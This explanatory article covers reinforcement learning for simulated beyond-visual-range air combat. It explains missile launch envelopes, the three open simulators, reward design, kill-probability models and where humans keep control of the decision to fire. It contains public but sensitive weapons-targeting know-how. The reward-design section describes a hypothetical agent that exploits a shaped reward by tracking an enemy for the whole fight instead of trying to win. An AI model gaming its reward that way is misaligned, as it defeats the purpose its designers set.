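# Deep reinforcement learning for air combat beyond visual range, and human control over the decision to fire

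## How air combat beyond visual range works

In air combat beyond visual range (BVR), aircraft crews detect each other only through sensors. They search with radar and fire guided missiles over tens of kilometres, and the fight may end before either pilot sees the other aircraft. Researchers now train programs to fly such fights in simulation using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, counted 3 publications from 2017 and 48 from 2023 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title. Some of these programs only steer the aircraft, while others also choose when to fire. Armed forces, states and researchers disagree about whether a machine should ever make that choice without a human.

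Radar made combat beyond visual range (BVR) possible. In *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a history written for a US defence research institute, Stillion (2015) puts the distance at which a pilot scanning the sky will notice another aircraft at about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km). Fighter radars of the mid-1960s could track a target at 15 nautical miles, and by the end of the Cold War they could do so at 40 or more, even against aircraft flying low over the ground. Stillion also compiled more than 1,450 claimed air-to-air victories since 1965. Guns dominated the early years, followed by heat-seeking missiles, and after 1990 most victories came from BVR engagements. But there were only 59 claims in the 23 years of that last period, and the winner almost always had better sensors and a longer-ranged missile, so these victories are weak evidence about a fight between equals.

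Almost every number below comes from simulated fights. *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2021), a study from Brazilian military research institutes, gives four reasons for using simulation: real BVR fights are rare, flying is expensive, airspace rules restrict exercises, and few air forces own aircraft that resemble those of their likely opponents.

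### One engagement from first contact to the end

In this example, two fighters, called blue and red as is usual in training exercises, approach each other from 100 km apart. Blue's radar picks up an echo from red. Blue might also have learned of red from a radar warning receiver, which detects red's radar emissions, or from a friendly aircraft that shares its sensor data by radio. One echo gives a position at one moment. Software joins successive echoes into a track, an estimate of the object's position and motion that the sensors maintain over time. Every later step depends on how good that estimate is.

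A track shows where something is and how fast it moves, but not whose it is. A coded reply to a radio signal can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply may mean an enemy or, as Stillion points out, a friend with a broken transponder. If blue's side establishes that red is an enemy, blue commits, meaning it turns toward red to attack. Blue usually tries to gain height and speed before it fires, because the missile starts with both.

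The missile's motor burns for only part of the flight. After that the missile coasts and loses speed to drag, which is why many types climb steeply after launch and travel through thin air for as long as they can. Most modern BVR missiles use active radar homing: each carries a small radar, the seeker, in its nose. A small antenna has a short reach, so at long range the missile starts out toward a predicted meeting point while blue's radar keeps tracking red and blue sends corrections by data link. Pilots call this supporting the missile, and engineers call it midcourse guidance. (Older semi-active missiles have no transmitter of their own. They home on the launching aircraft's radar energy as it bounces off the target, and so tie that aircraft to the target until impact.)

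The missile's seeker switches on near the target, and terminal guidance begins. The missile usually steers by proportional navigation, turning at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to the target is changing. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile is on a collision course and doesn't need to turn. A proximity fuze sets off the warhead when the missile passes close enough, so it doesn't need to hit the target directly.

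Red, meanwhile, may know very little about the missile. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presents an open simulator from the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and describes what a defender can realistically observe. An infrared sensor may detect the flash of a launch, which the crew can match to an aircraft they already track. The missile is too small for radar to follow at long range, so the simulator gives a defending agent the launch location and the time since launch, but not the missile's current position. The standard defence is to descend, because denser air slows the missile, and to turn away, because a longer chase uses up more of its energy. Red can also use jamming or decoys. Red may have fired a missile too, in which case blue faces the same problem at the same time.

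The missile either hits or runs out of speed. The survivors then leave, turn back for another attack, or continue until they can see each other. Dantas and colleagues note that a modern fight usually begins beyond visual range but may still end within it.

Sun and Tan (2026) give one example of how long a shot takes in *BVR Sim*, another open simulator for training agents. They fired a simulated AIM-120C5, a version of the main US radar-guided missile, at an F-16 flying straight 16.21 nautical miles (30 km) away. With plain proportional navigation, the missile took 36 seconds to hit and arrived at Mach 1.35. With a multi-stage guidance law that included a climb after launch, it took 28 seconds and arrived at Mach 1.71. Sun and Tan call this a "qualitative sanity check" and disclaim any validation of a real weapon. They no longer had the original trajectory records, and the target never turned,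 so the example supports only a rough estimate of about half a minute for a 30 km shot.

Missiles fired from farther away take longer to reach their targets. *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (2024) describes missiles that fly for up to several minutes, and Dantas and colleagues let each of their simulated two-against-two fights run for 12 minutes. A pilot in such a fight has more time than one in a dogfight, but the difficulty, according to the 2024 paper, is the amount of information to weigh in that time, particularly with more than one missile in the air.

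### Why one missile has several ranges

The distance a missile can fly is fairly fixed, but the distance from which it can hit a target varies because the target keeps moving after the launch. *PoKER* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating a missile's chance of success, defines the usual terms. Maximum range is the greatest distance from which the missile can reach a target that flies on without reacting. No-escape range is the shorter distance within which it should still catch a target that manoeuvres as hard as it can to escape. There is also a minimum range, below which the fuze has no time to arm. These limits change with the height, speed and heading of both aircraft, and together they make up the launch envelope, which pilots also call the weapon engagement zone.

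In an example with invented round numbers, a missile averages 900 metres per second over a useful flight of 60 seconds, so it covers 54 km. A target flying straight toward it at 300 metres per second covers another 18 km in that time, so the missile can reach it if launched from up to 72 km away. If the target instead reverses course at launch, the missile has to make up those 18 km and can reach it only from within 36 km. Real missiles slow down as they coast and real aircraft need time to turn, so the true figures differ, but a missile's range is always longer against an approaching target than against one flying away.

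According to the 2025 paper, a target inside the "no-escape" range may still escape by handling its engine well or using countermeasures.

An aircraft's computer can find the limits by simulating missile flights during the fight. The more common method is to simulate many flights beforehand, store the results in a table and interpolate between the entries. The pilot reads the limits off a cockpit display. In the wide stretch between maximum and no-escape range, whether a shot works depends on what the other pilot does. The limits don't show how likely a shot is to succeed there, so newer models try to estimate a probability of kill.

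### Firing early, supporting the missile and staying safe

Blue has reason to fire early, because a missile in the air forces red to defend, which leaves red in a poor position to attack. But a shot from near maximum range is the easiest to defeat, since red only has to turn and fly away. Blue also carries few missiles; in the 2021 study's simulations, each aircraft had four.

An early shot also takes longer to arrive, and blue has to support it for longer. A fighter's radar is in the nose and covers a sector ahead, so blue must keep flying roughly toward red to track it, which brings blue closer to red's missiles. If blue turns away too soon, the missile stops receiving corrections and heads for a predicted meeting point that red may no longer be flying toward. When the missile's seeker switches on, it may not find red.

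A missile fired from closer range is more likely to hit, but waiting to get closer is also risky. If both sides carry similar missiles, blue reaches its preferred firing distance at about the same time as red. Scukins and colleagues write that an aircraft that engages too soon may give away its position, and one that waits too long may be attacked first.

Published models resolve the conflict in different ways, often by leaving part of it out. *A Differential Game Approach for Beyond Visual Range Tactics* (2020) works out tactics for two sides whose missiles have about the same range. It gives heavy weight to the safety of the blue aircraft, so a blue aircraft within range of an interceptor fires and then retreats to evade return fire. The model uses one fixed firing distance instead of a launch envelope, so it omits the gap between maximum and no-escape range. *Supervised Machine Learning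 for Effective Missile Launch* (2022) looks for the best moment to fire, but it assumes that missiles need no help from the launching aircraft, which can therefore leave immediately without penalty. Its timing results may not apply to a missile that needs a minute of support. To judge a claim that a program has learned when to shoot, a reader needs to know which of these constraints the simulator included.

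The right balance also depends on the mission. In their 2021 study, Dantas and colleagues scored defensive patrols with an index that gives a weight of 0.2 to the share of missiles left, 0.4 to staying near the patrol point and 0.4 to keeping the enemy away from it. The index has no separate term for shooting down enemy aircraft, so a pilot who fires once, turns the enemy back and goes home with three missiles scores well.

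### Four decisions, and who makes them

The four decisions in an engagement that matter most for human control are whether the object is hostile, whether to fire, how long to support the missile, and when to leave. In a crewed fighter today, humans make all four decisions, though the same person does not always make them all.

Of these judgments, deciding whether a contact is hostile involves the most people. Commanders set identification criteria before the flight, and aircrew apply them together with controllers on the ground or aboard a radar aircraft. US forces separate this identification from permission to shoot, even in their radio terms. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), the common code book of the US services, defines a BOGEY as a contact of unknown identity and a BANDIT as a contact that meets the criteria for an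 enemy. The BANDIT entry adds that the term "does not imply direction or authority to engage".

The decision to fire a weapon at a particular target is the engagement decision. The pilot makes it and releases the missile, within limits that others have set. Rules of engagement say when force is lawful and permitted. A "shot philosophy", which planners fix before take-off, says where between maximum and no-escape range to fire. Controllers can take part as well: ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), the manual for radio traffic between controllers and aircrew, has separate entries for committing to an intercept, for shooting and for declaring a contact hostile. What remains is judgment. Dantas and colleagues observe that the choice to go after a particular aircraft commonly rests on the pilot's experience alone. (They use "engagement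 decision" for that earlier choice to turn and attack, so their phrase covers more than the shot.)

The pilot also decides how long to support the missile. The radar and data link send it corrections automatically as long as the pilot holds a heading that keeps the target in the radar's view.

The pilot also decides when to leave. The 2021 study models this with two manoeuvres, called Abort and Break. In an Abort, the aircraft moves away from its most important threat. In a Break, it makes a diving turn because its sensors have detected an incoming missile. The simulated pilots have separate thresholds for the risk they will accept before and after firing. This fits the need to support a missile in flight, which gives a pilot a reason to stay a little longer.

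Firing is the only step a crew cannot reverse. Until launch, the crew can change its judgment about which aircraft are hostile, and it can turn away and come back. After launch, it can stop sending the missile target updates, which makes a hit less likely but does not recall the missile. Once the missile's seeker has found a target, the missile no longer needs those updates.

### Reinforcement learning in plain words

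Software could in principle take over any of the four decisions. In reinforcement learning, the software that observes the fight and chooses actions is called the agent. A small exercise from BVR Gym, in which one aircraft tries to escape one missile, illustrates the other terms.

At each step the agent receives an observation, here nine numbers: its own altitude, speed, rate of descent and heading, the distance, direction and altitude of the missile's launch point, the missile's launch speed, and the time since launch. The agent then chooses an action, here a desired heading, altitude and throttle setting, and an autopilot flies the aircraft accordingly. The environment returns a reward, a number that the designers define and the agent is trained to maximise. In this exercise the reward is zero until the final step, when it equals the smallest distance reached between the aircraft and the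 missile, so a hit gives a reward of zero and a wide miss gives a large one. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers.

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the expected value of the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. BVR combat strains this arrangement because so little happens for so long. BVR Sim lets the agent act every 0.4 seconds, so the missile flights of 28 and 36 seconds span 70 and 90 steps. With γ at 0.99, a typical choice, a reward 70 steps away counts for about half its value and one 90 steps away for about 40 per cent. In between, the agent has taken dozens of other actions,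 any of which might have caused the hit or the miss. Scukins and colleagues name these sparse rewards as a reason why BVR is harder to learn than close combat.

The agent learns by trying actions, mostly bad ones at first, without being told which are right. Training makes the choices that led to higher reward more likely. Sun and Tan trained pairs of aircraft for about 22.5 million steps, or roughly 104 days of continuous flying at 0.4 seconds a step. Only a simulator can supply that much practice, and the agent learns whatever the simulator contains, including its errors. The missile model in BVR Gym, for instance, is based on public estimates because the performance of real missiles is secret.

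The agent also needs an opponent to train against, which designers can script by hand. Scukins and colleagues, for example, scripted one that puts its own safety first. But an agent that trains against a single script may learn to beat only that script. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opponent improves as the agent does and no one has to script it.

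Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most common training algorithm in this field, and Pierron and Lahire describe it as a standard baseline. PPO runs a batch of fights with the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It clips each adjustment so one lucky or unlucky batch cannot change the policy much.

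## The engagement as a reinforcement learning problem

Before PPO or a similar algorithm can train an agent, someone has to define the fight as a decision problem by specifying what the agent observes, what actions it can take and what rewards it receives. The general form of this problem comes from textbooks, but the details vary between simulators and determine which decisions the agent makes and which the simulator makes for it.

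### The formal problem

The simplest way to model the engagement is as a Markov decision process. At time step t, the fight is in state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. The agent then receives a reward rₜ, and the fight moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. "Markov" means that the present state contains all the information relevant to what happens next. For blue and red, the state must therefore include the position, speed and heading of both aircraft, the missiles each has left, and the position, speed and seeker status of every missile in the air.

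No pilot knows all of that. Blue can't count the missiles under red's wings, and red can't follow blue's missile for most of its flight. Researchers describe this situation with a partially observable process, which Pierron and Lahire write for several agents as

⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Ωᵢ}, O, {Rᵢ}, γ⟩

N is the set of agents, for example the two aircraft of a blue pair. S is the set of all possible states of the fight, and Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i, such as turning, climbing and perhaps firing. P is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state after the agents act. In a simulator, it consists of the flight physics and the radar and missile models. Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O is the rule that produces an observation from the true state, so radar range and blind sectors belong to O. Rᵢ is the reward function of agent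 i, and γ is the discount factor.

A scripted red is part of the transition rule because its reactions follow fixed instructions. In self-play, red's policy changes during training, so a manoeuvre that worked for blue earlier may later fail even though the physics is the same.

The agent's objective is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the expected value of the reward sum given in the previous section. This is an average over all the fights that could follow, which vary with the starting positions and red's moves. They also vary with the policy's own random choices, since during training a policy usually gives each action a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

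A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. By this measure, firing now is better than waiting exactly when Q(s, fire) is greater than Q(s, wait). Rules of engagement affect this choice only if the designers build them into the reward or block the fire action when the rules forbid a shot.

The agent has to make the comparison from observations, and a single observation can be misleading. An empty radar picture looks the same whether red was never there or left the beam two seconds ago. Some designers therefore give the agent a short history of observations. According to Sun and Tan, BVR Gym supplies a 40-by-15 array of numbers covering successive moments. Others use recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps.

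### What the simulators leave to the agent

*B-ACE* (Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro, 2024) presents a third open simulator, in addition to BVR Gym and BVR Sim from the previous section. Kuroswiski is a fighter pilot and lieutenant colonel in the Brazilian Air Force. The three simulators divide the work between agent and simulator differently.

| Simulator | Movement commands from the agent | Who decides when to fire | Who picks the target |
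|---|---|---|---|
| BVR Gym | Heading, altitude, throttle | Simulator | Simulator |
| B-ACE | Heading, altitude, tightness of turn | Agent | Simulator |
| BVR Sim | Heading, altitude, speed | Agent | Simulator |

In BVR Gym the missile launches automatically, so the agent does not decide whether or when to fire. An agent that wins has learned to fly into positions from which the automatic shot works, and its win rate is not evidence of how well it would make that decision.

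In B-ACE, the agent acts once a second. It chooses a change of heading of up to 180 degrees either way, a change of altitude, a desired g-force (how hard the aircraft turns) and a fire input. Only a fire input of +1.0 requests a missile launch. The default aircraft carries up to six missiles, each of which flies for 50 seconds at no more than 3,600 km/h and so covers at most 50 km. After a launch, the aircraft has to keep the target on its radar until the missile is within 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) of the target. The agent's choice of heading therefore also determines how long it keeps the target on radar.

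Other parts of B-ACE make the agent's task easier than a real pilot's. The radar detects any enemy inside a volume that reaches 50 nautical miles ahead and spans 60 degrees horizontally and vertically. The observation includes the maximum and no-escape ranges of the agent's missile against the tracked enemy, and of the enemy's missile against the agent. A real pilot would have only an intelligence estimate of the enemy missile's ranges. The model also leaves out fuel consumption and assumes that radio links between friendly aircraft never fail.

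BVR Sim gives the agent 15 heading changes, 15 altitude changes, 9 speed changes and a yes-or-no choice to fire, which makes 4,050 possible combinations at each 0.4-second step. Choosing to fire only sends a request, and the simulator's own logic then looks for and selects an eligible tracked target and an available missile. Sun and Tan kept fields for target and weapon in the lower-level commands, so a later version could let the agent choose them.

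The agent's actions can also be whole tactics. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023), a short proposal that reports no results, gives the agent six: patrol, commit, abort, break, fire and support. Such an agent would take over three of the four decisions from the previous section: whether to fire, how long to support the missile and when to leave.

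Much of the published work on BVR tactics uses WUKONG, a simulator whose code is not public, so outside researchers can't inspect its transition and observation rules or repeat the experiments. Pierron and Lahire report that agents in WUKONG choose high-level manoeuvres, and that in the earlier studies agents saw the opponent perfectly and used radar only to lock on and guide missiles. They also list radar detection for a 2024 WUKONG study, so the simulator or its settings may have changed.

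### Why tactics and flight control are separate

In BVR Sim, the agent chooses a new heading and a conventional flight controller moves the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle to reach it. B-ACE similarly assumes that the aircraft can already fly as commanded. Kuroswiski and his co-authors illustrate the reason with a 180-degree turn at maximum performance, a common manoeuvre in BVR combat. If the agent moved the control surfaces itself, it would have to learn how to fly such a turn before it could learn when one is useful.

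Learning to manoeuvre takes a long time. Pierron and Lahire cite the training times of a Lockheed Martin team in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated close-range contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The team trained its low-level manoeuvring policies for nearly a month and the networks that chose among them for up to a week.

The two layers also run at different rates. BVR Sim's faster version updates the flight physics at least every 0.02 seconds, because longer steps would make the calculation unstable or inaccurate, but a tactical decision every 0.4 seconds is frequent enough. If the agent acted at the physics rate, a 30-second missile flight would span 1,500 decisions instead of 75, and it would be much harder to determine which of them led to the hit.

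A common set of commands also lets one policy fly several types of aircraft, although Sun and Tan's test of this worked much better when each type had its own controller settings. The lower layer can be a neural network instead of a conventional controller. The Light Aircraft Game, an open simulator mainly for close combat, uses a network trained with PPO to carry out the tactical commands.

Piao, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discovering Expert-Level Air Combat Knowledge via Deep Excitatory-Inhibitory Factorized Reinforcement Learning* that most methods with fixed decision intervals concentrate on what to do and neglect when to do it, so they sometimes miss the best moment. Their agent, trained in WUKONG, also learns when to make its decisions. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 600 metres per second close 600 metres between one B-ACE decision and the next. That distance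 is small compared with a launch range of tens of kilometres, but large when a missile is about to arrive.

The fire command is a single number, separate from the commands that fly the aircraft, so engineers could in principle withhold it until a human approves the shot while the policy keeps flying. But a policy trained with instant firing may choose poor positions if approval takes ten seconds, because its training included no such delay.

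### The simulator supplies the enemy's identity

In the code words of the US services, every opposing aircraft in these simulators is a BANDIT from the start and never a BOGEY.

In B-ACE, all the observation fields about opponents refer to a "tracked enemy", and the radar volume determines only whether the agent detects that enemy. The agent may be unsure whether an enemy is present, but it always knows whether an aircraft it has detected is an enemy. In BVR Sim, the observation has a row of 40 numbers for each aircraft, and the listed attributes include "team relation". The simulator keeps a list of detected enemies and selects targets for the agent. Sun and Tan include the choice of "whether a radar track is actionable" among the difficulties of BVR combat, but their default interface checks only for an eligible tracked target and an available weapon.

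In BVR Gym and the early WUKONG studies, the opponent is always visible. Nothing in Pierron and Lahire's account of the WUKONG studies suggests that they include neutral or misidentified aircraft, although outsiders cannot confirm this from the code. The 2023 proposal gives its agent data on the "nearest detected target", which again assumes that someone has already identified the object.

An agent trained in B-ACE or BVR Sim can learn when to fire at an enemy, but it can't learn whether an aircraft is hostile or whether attacking it would be lawful. Its training contains no airliners, no friendly aircraft with broken transponders and no pilots trying to surrender. The published reward terms include no penalty for shooting down the wrong aircraft, because that mistake can't happen in the simulation. Win rates from these simulators therefore can't be used to estimate how often the agent would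 attack the wrong aircraft in real airspace. If another system wrongly labelled an airliner as an enemy, the agent's training would not have taught it to detect the error.

The mathematics doesn't force this omission. A designer could make each contact's true identity part of the hidden state, give the agent uncertain clues about it and subtract a penalty for hitting the wrong aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that destroying an enemy earns 3 points, destroying anything else costs 27, and every missile hits. If p is the probability that the contact is an enemy, a shot has a positive expected value when

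3p − 27(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is greater than 0.9. The designer who chose the number 27 would have decided how sure the machine must be before it fires. Lawfulness is harder to treat this way, since it also depends on orders and circumstances that none of these simulators represents.

### The reward as a weighted sum

Designers usually build the reward from several terms. At each step,

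r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f measures something that happened or the quality of the present position, and each w is a weight that sets how much it counts. Sun and Tan use this form. Some of their terms concern position: distance, altitude, speed, and how well the aircraft closes on its target and tracks it. Others concern missiles, with penalties for launches and duplicate launches and a term for whether the missile hit. The agent can also earn reward for evading a missile, for surviving and for winning. A weight of zero switches a term off.

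The default values in B-ACE show how such a sum works.

| Event or condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completing the mission | +10 |
| Hitting an enemy | +3 |
| Being hit | −5 |
| Firing a missile | −0.1 |
| Missing with a missile | −0.5 |
| Losing track of an enemy | −0.1 |
| Keeping track of an enemy | +0.001 |
| Trying to fire when no shot is possible | −0.001 |
| Mission shaping, such as staying near the defended position | 0.001 |

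If a blue pair defends a position against two attackers and destroys both with one missile each, it earns 10 + 3 + 3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 15.8 points before discounting and the small terms. Kuroswiski and colleagues saw rewards approach 16 when their agents fought opponents that flew on without reacting. Trading one aircraft for another lowers the score, since a hit adds 3 points and being hit subtracts 5. But the defenders can earn the 10 points for the mission without hitting anyone, by keeping the attackers away for long enough. The choice of these values reflects a judgment about the purpose of the fight, and it also affects when firing is worthwhile for an agent.

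The rewards for completing the mission or hitting an enemy are sparse, meaning they arrive rarely. At the start of training, an agent acts almost at random and may go through many fights without a hit. If nearly all those fights end with the same reward, the algorithm cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones. Designers therefore add shaped rewards, also called dense rewards, which give small, frequent feedback for behavior that usually helps, such as keeping an enemy on radar.

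Shaped rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. A full B-ACE fight lasts 30 minutes, or 1,800 decisions. If the agent earned 0.001 points per decision for keeping track of an enemy, it would earn 1.8 points over the fight, less than for one hit. At 0.01 per decision, it would earn 18 points before discounting, more than for the clean victory above, so it could maximise its reward by tracking red for the full 30 minutes instead of trying to win.

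Researchers disagree about how much to rely on shaped rewards. *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021) treats air combat as a sparse-reward problem and compares its method with two alternatives, one trained on the sparse reward alone and the other on the sparse reward plus a shaped one. *Tactical intent-driven autonomous air combat behavior generation method* reports that combining sparse and dense rewards can harm the policy.

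One kind of shaped reward avoids the problem in theory. The designer defines a score Φ for how good a position is and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. In the discounted sum, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. If Φ is zero when the fight ends, only −Φ(first state) remains, and the agent can't change the state it starts from. The extra reward therefore guides learning without changing which policy is best. A fixed reward for every second of radar contact doesn't have this form, because the agent receives it repeatedly for the same position.

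### A hit that comes 75 steps after the shot

Shaping helps an agent find its first hits, but the reward for a hit still arrives long after the decision to fire. Suppose a missile needs 30 seconds to reach its target in a simulator with steps of 0.4 seconds. The hit comes 30 / 0.4 = 75 steps after the launch, so at the moment of firing its reward is discounted to γ⁷⁵ of its full value. With γ = 0.99 that is 0.47, so a hit worth 3 points would count for 1.4. With γ = 0.999 it is 0.93, and the same hit would count for 2.8. Any penalty for firing, by contrast, applies immediately and in full.

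The step length matters as much as the discount factor. B-ACE's agent acts once a second, so the same 30-second flight takes 30 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the hit keeps 0.74 of its value. Two studies that both report a discount factor of 0.99 may therefore discount rewards at quite different rates per second.

With a discount factor close to 1, the agent needs more fights to estimate the value of its present action reliably. At 0.999, events several minutes away still affect that value, and many of them depend on luck or on red's choices.

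A higher discount factor also does not show which actions before the impact deserve credit for the hit. Jiang, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, address this by linking the hit to the launch and moving the reward for the hit back to the launch step. They report a win rate above 75 per cent in simulation and more than 55 per cent better sampling efficiency than their baseline, so the agent learned more from the same amount of simulated experience.

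Their method suits a missile that guides itself from the moment of launch. If blue has to support the missile, the hit also depends on what blue does after launch, and an agent that receives all the credit at launch may undervalue holding the target on radar. Jiang and colleagues also build on a version of the algorithm in which rules set by human experts limit the distance, altitude and timing of a launch, and the agent learns to fire within those limits.

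## The decision to fire a missile

Suppose blue's cockpit display shows that red is within the set of distances that make up the missile's launch envelope, and that a missile fired now has a 40 per cent chance of destroying red. Whether blue should fire also depends on how much a hit is worth, how bad it would be for blue to waste a missile or lose the aircraft, and how the odds would change if blue waited.

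Research papers often do not distinguish between the three. *Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch* presents a model that predicts whether a shot will destroy its target, and describes this as estimating the most effective moment to launch. But a shot with a good chance now may have a better chance in ten seconds, and the model does not compare the two.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple simulator of close combat. Each aircraft has a cannon that covers a cone up to 2 or 4.5 km long, depending on the aircraft type. A cannon shot destroys a target inside the cone with a probability of 0.70 or 0.85. The decision to attack is separate from both the cone, which is the weapon's envelope, and the probability, which is a kill estimate. A learned policy, called the commander,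 assigns each aircraft to fight or to escape.

### Predicting how far the missile reaches

An envelope predictor is trained by supervised learning, which means it learns from examples with known answers, in this case simulated launches. In *Weapon Engagement Zone Maximum Launch Range Estimation Using a Deep Neural Network*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021) simulated 50,000 sets of launch conditions and recorded the missile's maximum range in each. The network received seven inputs: the altitude, speed and pitch of the shooter, and the altitude, speed, heading and relative direction of the target. Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between its predicted range and the simulated range.

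The simulations took about seven hours. An earlier study of the same problem used 222 million runs. Dantas and colleagues needed far fewer because they spread their trial conditions evenly over the possible values instead of testing every combination.

The network's predictions for launches not used in training were wrong by 0.58 nautical miles (1.1 km) on average, against a mean range of 13.13 nautical miles (24 km). The predictions accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the simulated ranges. The root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 1.10 nautical miles, so some predictions were off by much more than the average. These figures do not cover the longest shots, because the researchers had removed ranges above 33.28 nautical miles as outliers. They had also removed launches that pilots considered implausible.

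The errors measure how closely the network matches the simulator. If the simulated missile had too little drag, the network would learn ranges that are too long and could still score 99 per cent. Even if the maximum range is accurate, few pilots may want to fire from that distance. Dantas and colleagues note that the missile will most likely miss if the target manoeuvres at all.

### Predicting the chance of a kill

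PoKER, the model that Dantas and colleagues published in 2025, estimates the chance of success between the limits of the envelope. The researchers simulated 10 million launches over about 40 days. To the seven inputs of the envelope predictor, they added the distance to the target, how long the target waits before reacting, how far it turns and how hard it turns. They later dropped how hard it turns because this was closely correlated with how far it turns.

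Each simulation produced a miss distance, the smallest separation between missile and target. A separate warhead model converted this distance into a probability of kill. The researchers assumed the same missile speed, target speed and angle of approach for every conversion, so a slow missile and a fast one received the same probability if they passed equally close to the target.

The researchers trained three kinds of model on these results. A neural network did best, with an average error of 2.33 percentage points, compared with 5.04 for a decision-tree method and 11.52 for a polynomial formula. The network accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the simulated probabilities. Its root-mean-square error was 7.20 points, about three times its average error, which suggests that most predictions were close and a minority were far off.

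In these tests, however, the network was given the target's delay before reacting and the size of its turn, which a pilot about to fire does not know. For use in flight, Dantas and colleagues assume that the target turns directly away from the shooter, with a small random variation, after a delay of 15 to 30 seconds that depends on which way it was facing. Military experts helped to choose these values, and an independent group judged them plausible. The average error of 2.33 points does not include any error from these assumptions, so the error in a real fight would probably be larger. A target that turned away five seconds after launch would also fall outside the training data, whose shortest delay was 15 seconds.

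The researchers propose to show the probability on a cockpit display next to the maximum and no-escape ranges. This probability assumes that red reacts as the experts expect and that the real missile behaves like the simulated one. They did not compare the model with real launches, and they leave weather and electronic warfare to future work. They say any benefit to pilots depends heavily on the model's assumptions and needs further validation.

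More recently, *Probabilistic Weapon Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (2025) uses a network to estimate how likely an evading aircraft is to be inside a pursuer's envelope, or engagement zone, when the pursuer's characteristics are uncertain. An aircraft inside the zone can still escape, so a 90 per cent chance of being inside it does not mean a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed.

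### Wasted missiles and missed chances

A model can also give a yes-or-no prediction of whether a shot will destroy its target. *Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch* compared seven methods of making this prediction on 153,606 shots from 7,200 simulated fights. Only 12 per cent of the shots destroyed their target, so a model that always predicted a miss would have been 88 per cent accurate but useless to a pilot.

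Precision and recall are two other, more informative measures. Precision is the share of shots predicted to kill that do kill, and recall is the share of all killing shots that the model identifies. Firing only when a model predicts a kill wastes missiles if its precision is low and misses chances to kill if its recall is low. The table applies the published precision and recall of three of the models to 1,000 possible shots, of which 120 would kill. "Rebalanced" means that the researchers added artificial examples of kills to the training data.

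| Model | Shots it predicts will kill | Kills among them | Misses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Random forest, rebalanced | 153 | 63 | 89 |
| Neural network, rebalanced | 366 | 98 | 268 |

(The random forest's kills and misses don't add up to 153 because of rounding.)

A pilot who followed the support vector machine would use about 1.4 missiles per kill but pass up 98 of the 120 good shots. A pilot who followed the neural network would pass up only 22 of them but use 3.7 missiles per kill, more than the three carried by the smaller of the two blue fighters in the study. The random forest had the best F1 score, 0.465, but that score treats precision and recall as equally important. An air force that is short of missiles may care more about precision, and one defending a city against bombers may care more about recall, so the choice among these models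 depends partly on which mistake the air force considers worse.

The simulated blue pilots had instructions to fire at between 50 and 70 per cent of the launch envelope, and the red pilots at 60 per cent. The data therefore gave the models little evidence about pilots who fire much earlier or later.

### Predicting whether an attack is worth starting

In a 2021 study of engagement support, Dantas and colleagues used a model to predict how well an attack would go, whether or not it led to a shot, which is broader than predicting a kill. They ran 3,729 simulated fights between two pairs of aircraft and extracted 10,316 engagements. The model received 17 inputs describing the start of each engagement, including the positions of the two aircraft, the missile ranges of both sides, the firing rules and how much risk the pilot would accept before and after shooting. It predicted the average value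 of the mission index from the start of the attack until the aircraft first turned defensive.

The model accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, and had a root-mean-square error of 0.054. The index averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so always predicting 0.53 would have given an error of about 0.12, more than twice the model's.

The share of missiles left counts for 0.2 of the index, so firing one of an aircraft's four missiles lowers the index by 0.05, slightly less than the model's typical error. If both enemies move from 8 km to 12 km from the patrol point, the index rises by almost 0.4, about eight times the loss from firing one missile. The experts who set the weights may never have considered this trade-off between missiles and distance.

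Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not indicate which action is better for a pilot. A predicted 0.6 for attacking now is useful only when compared with a prediction for waiting or staying on patrol. The index also has no term for losing the pilot's own aircraft or attacking the wrong aircraft.

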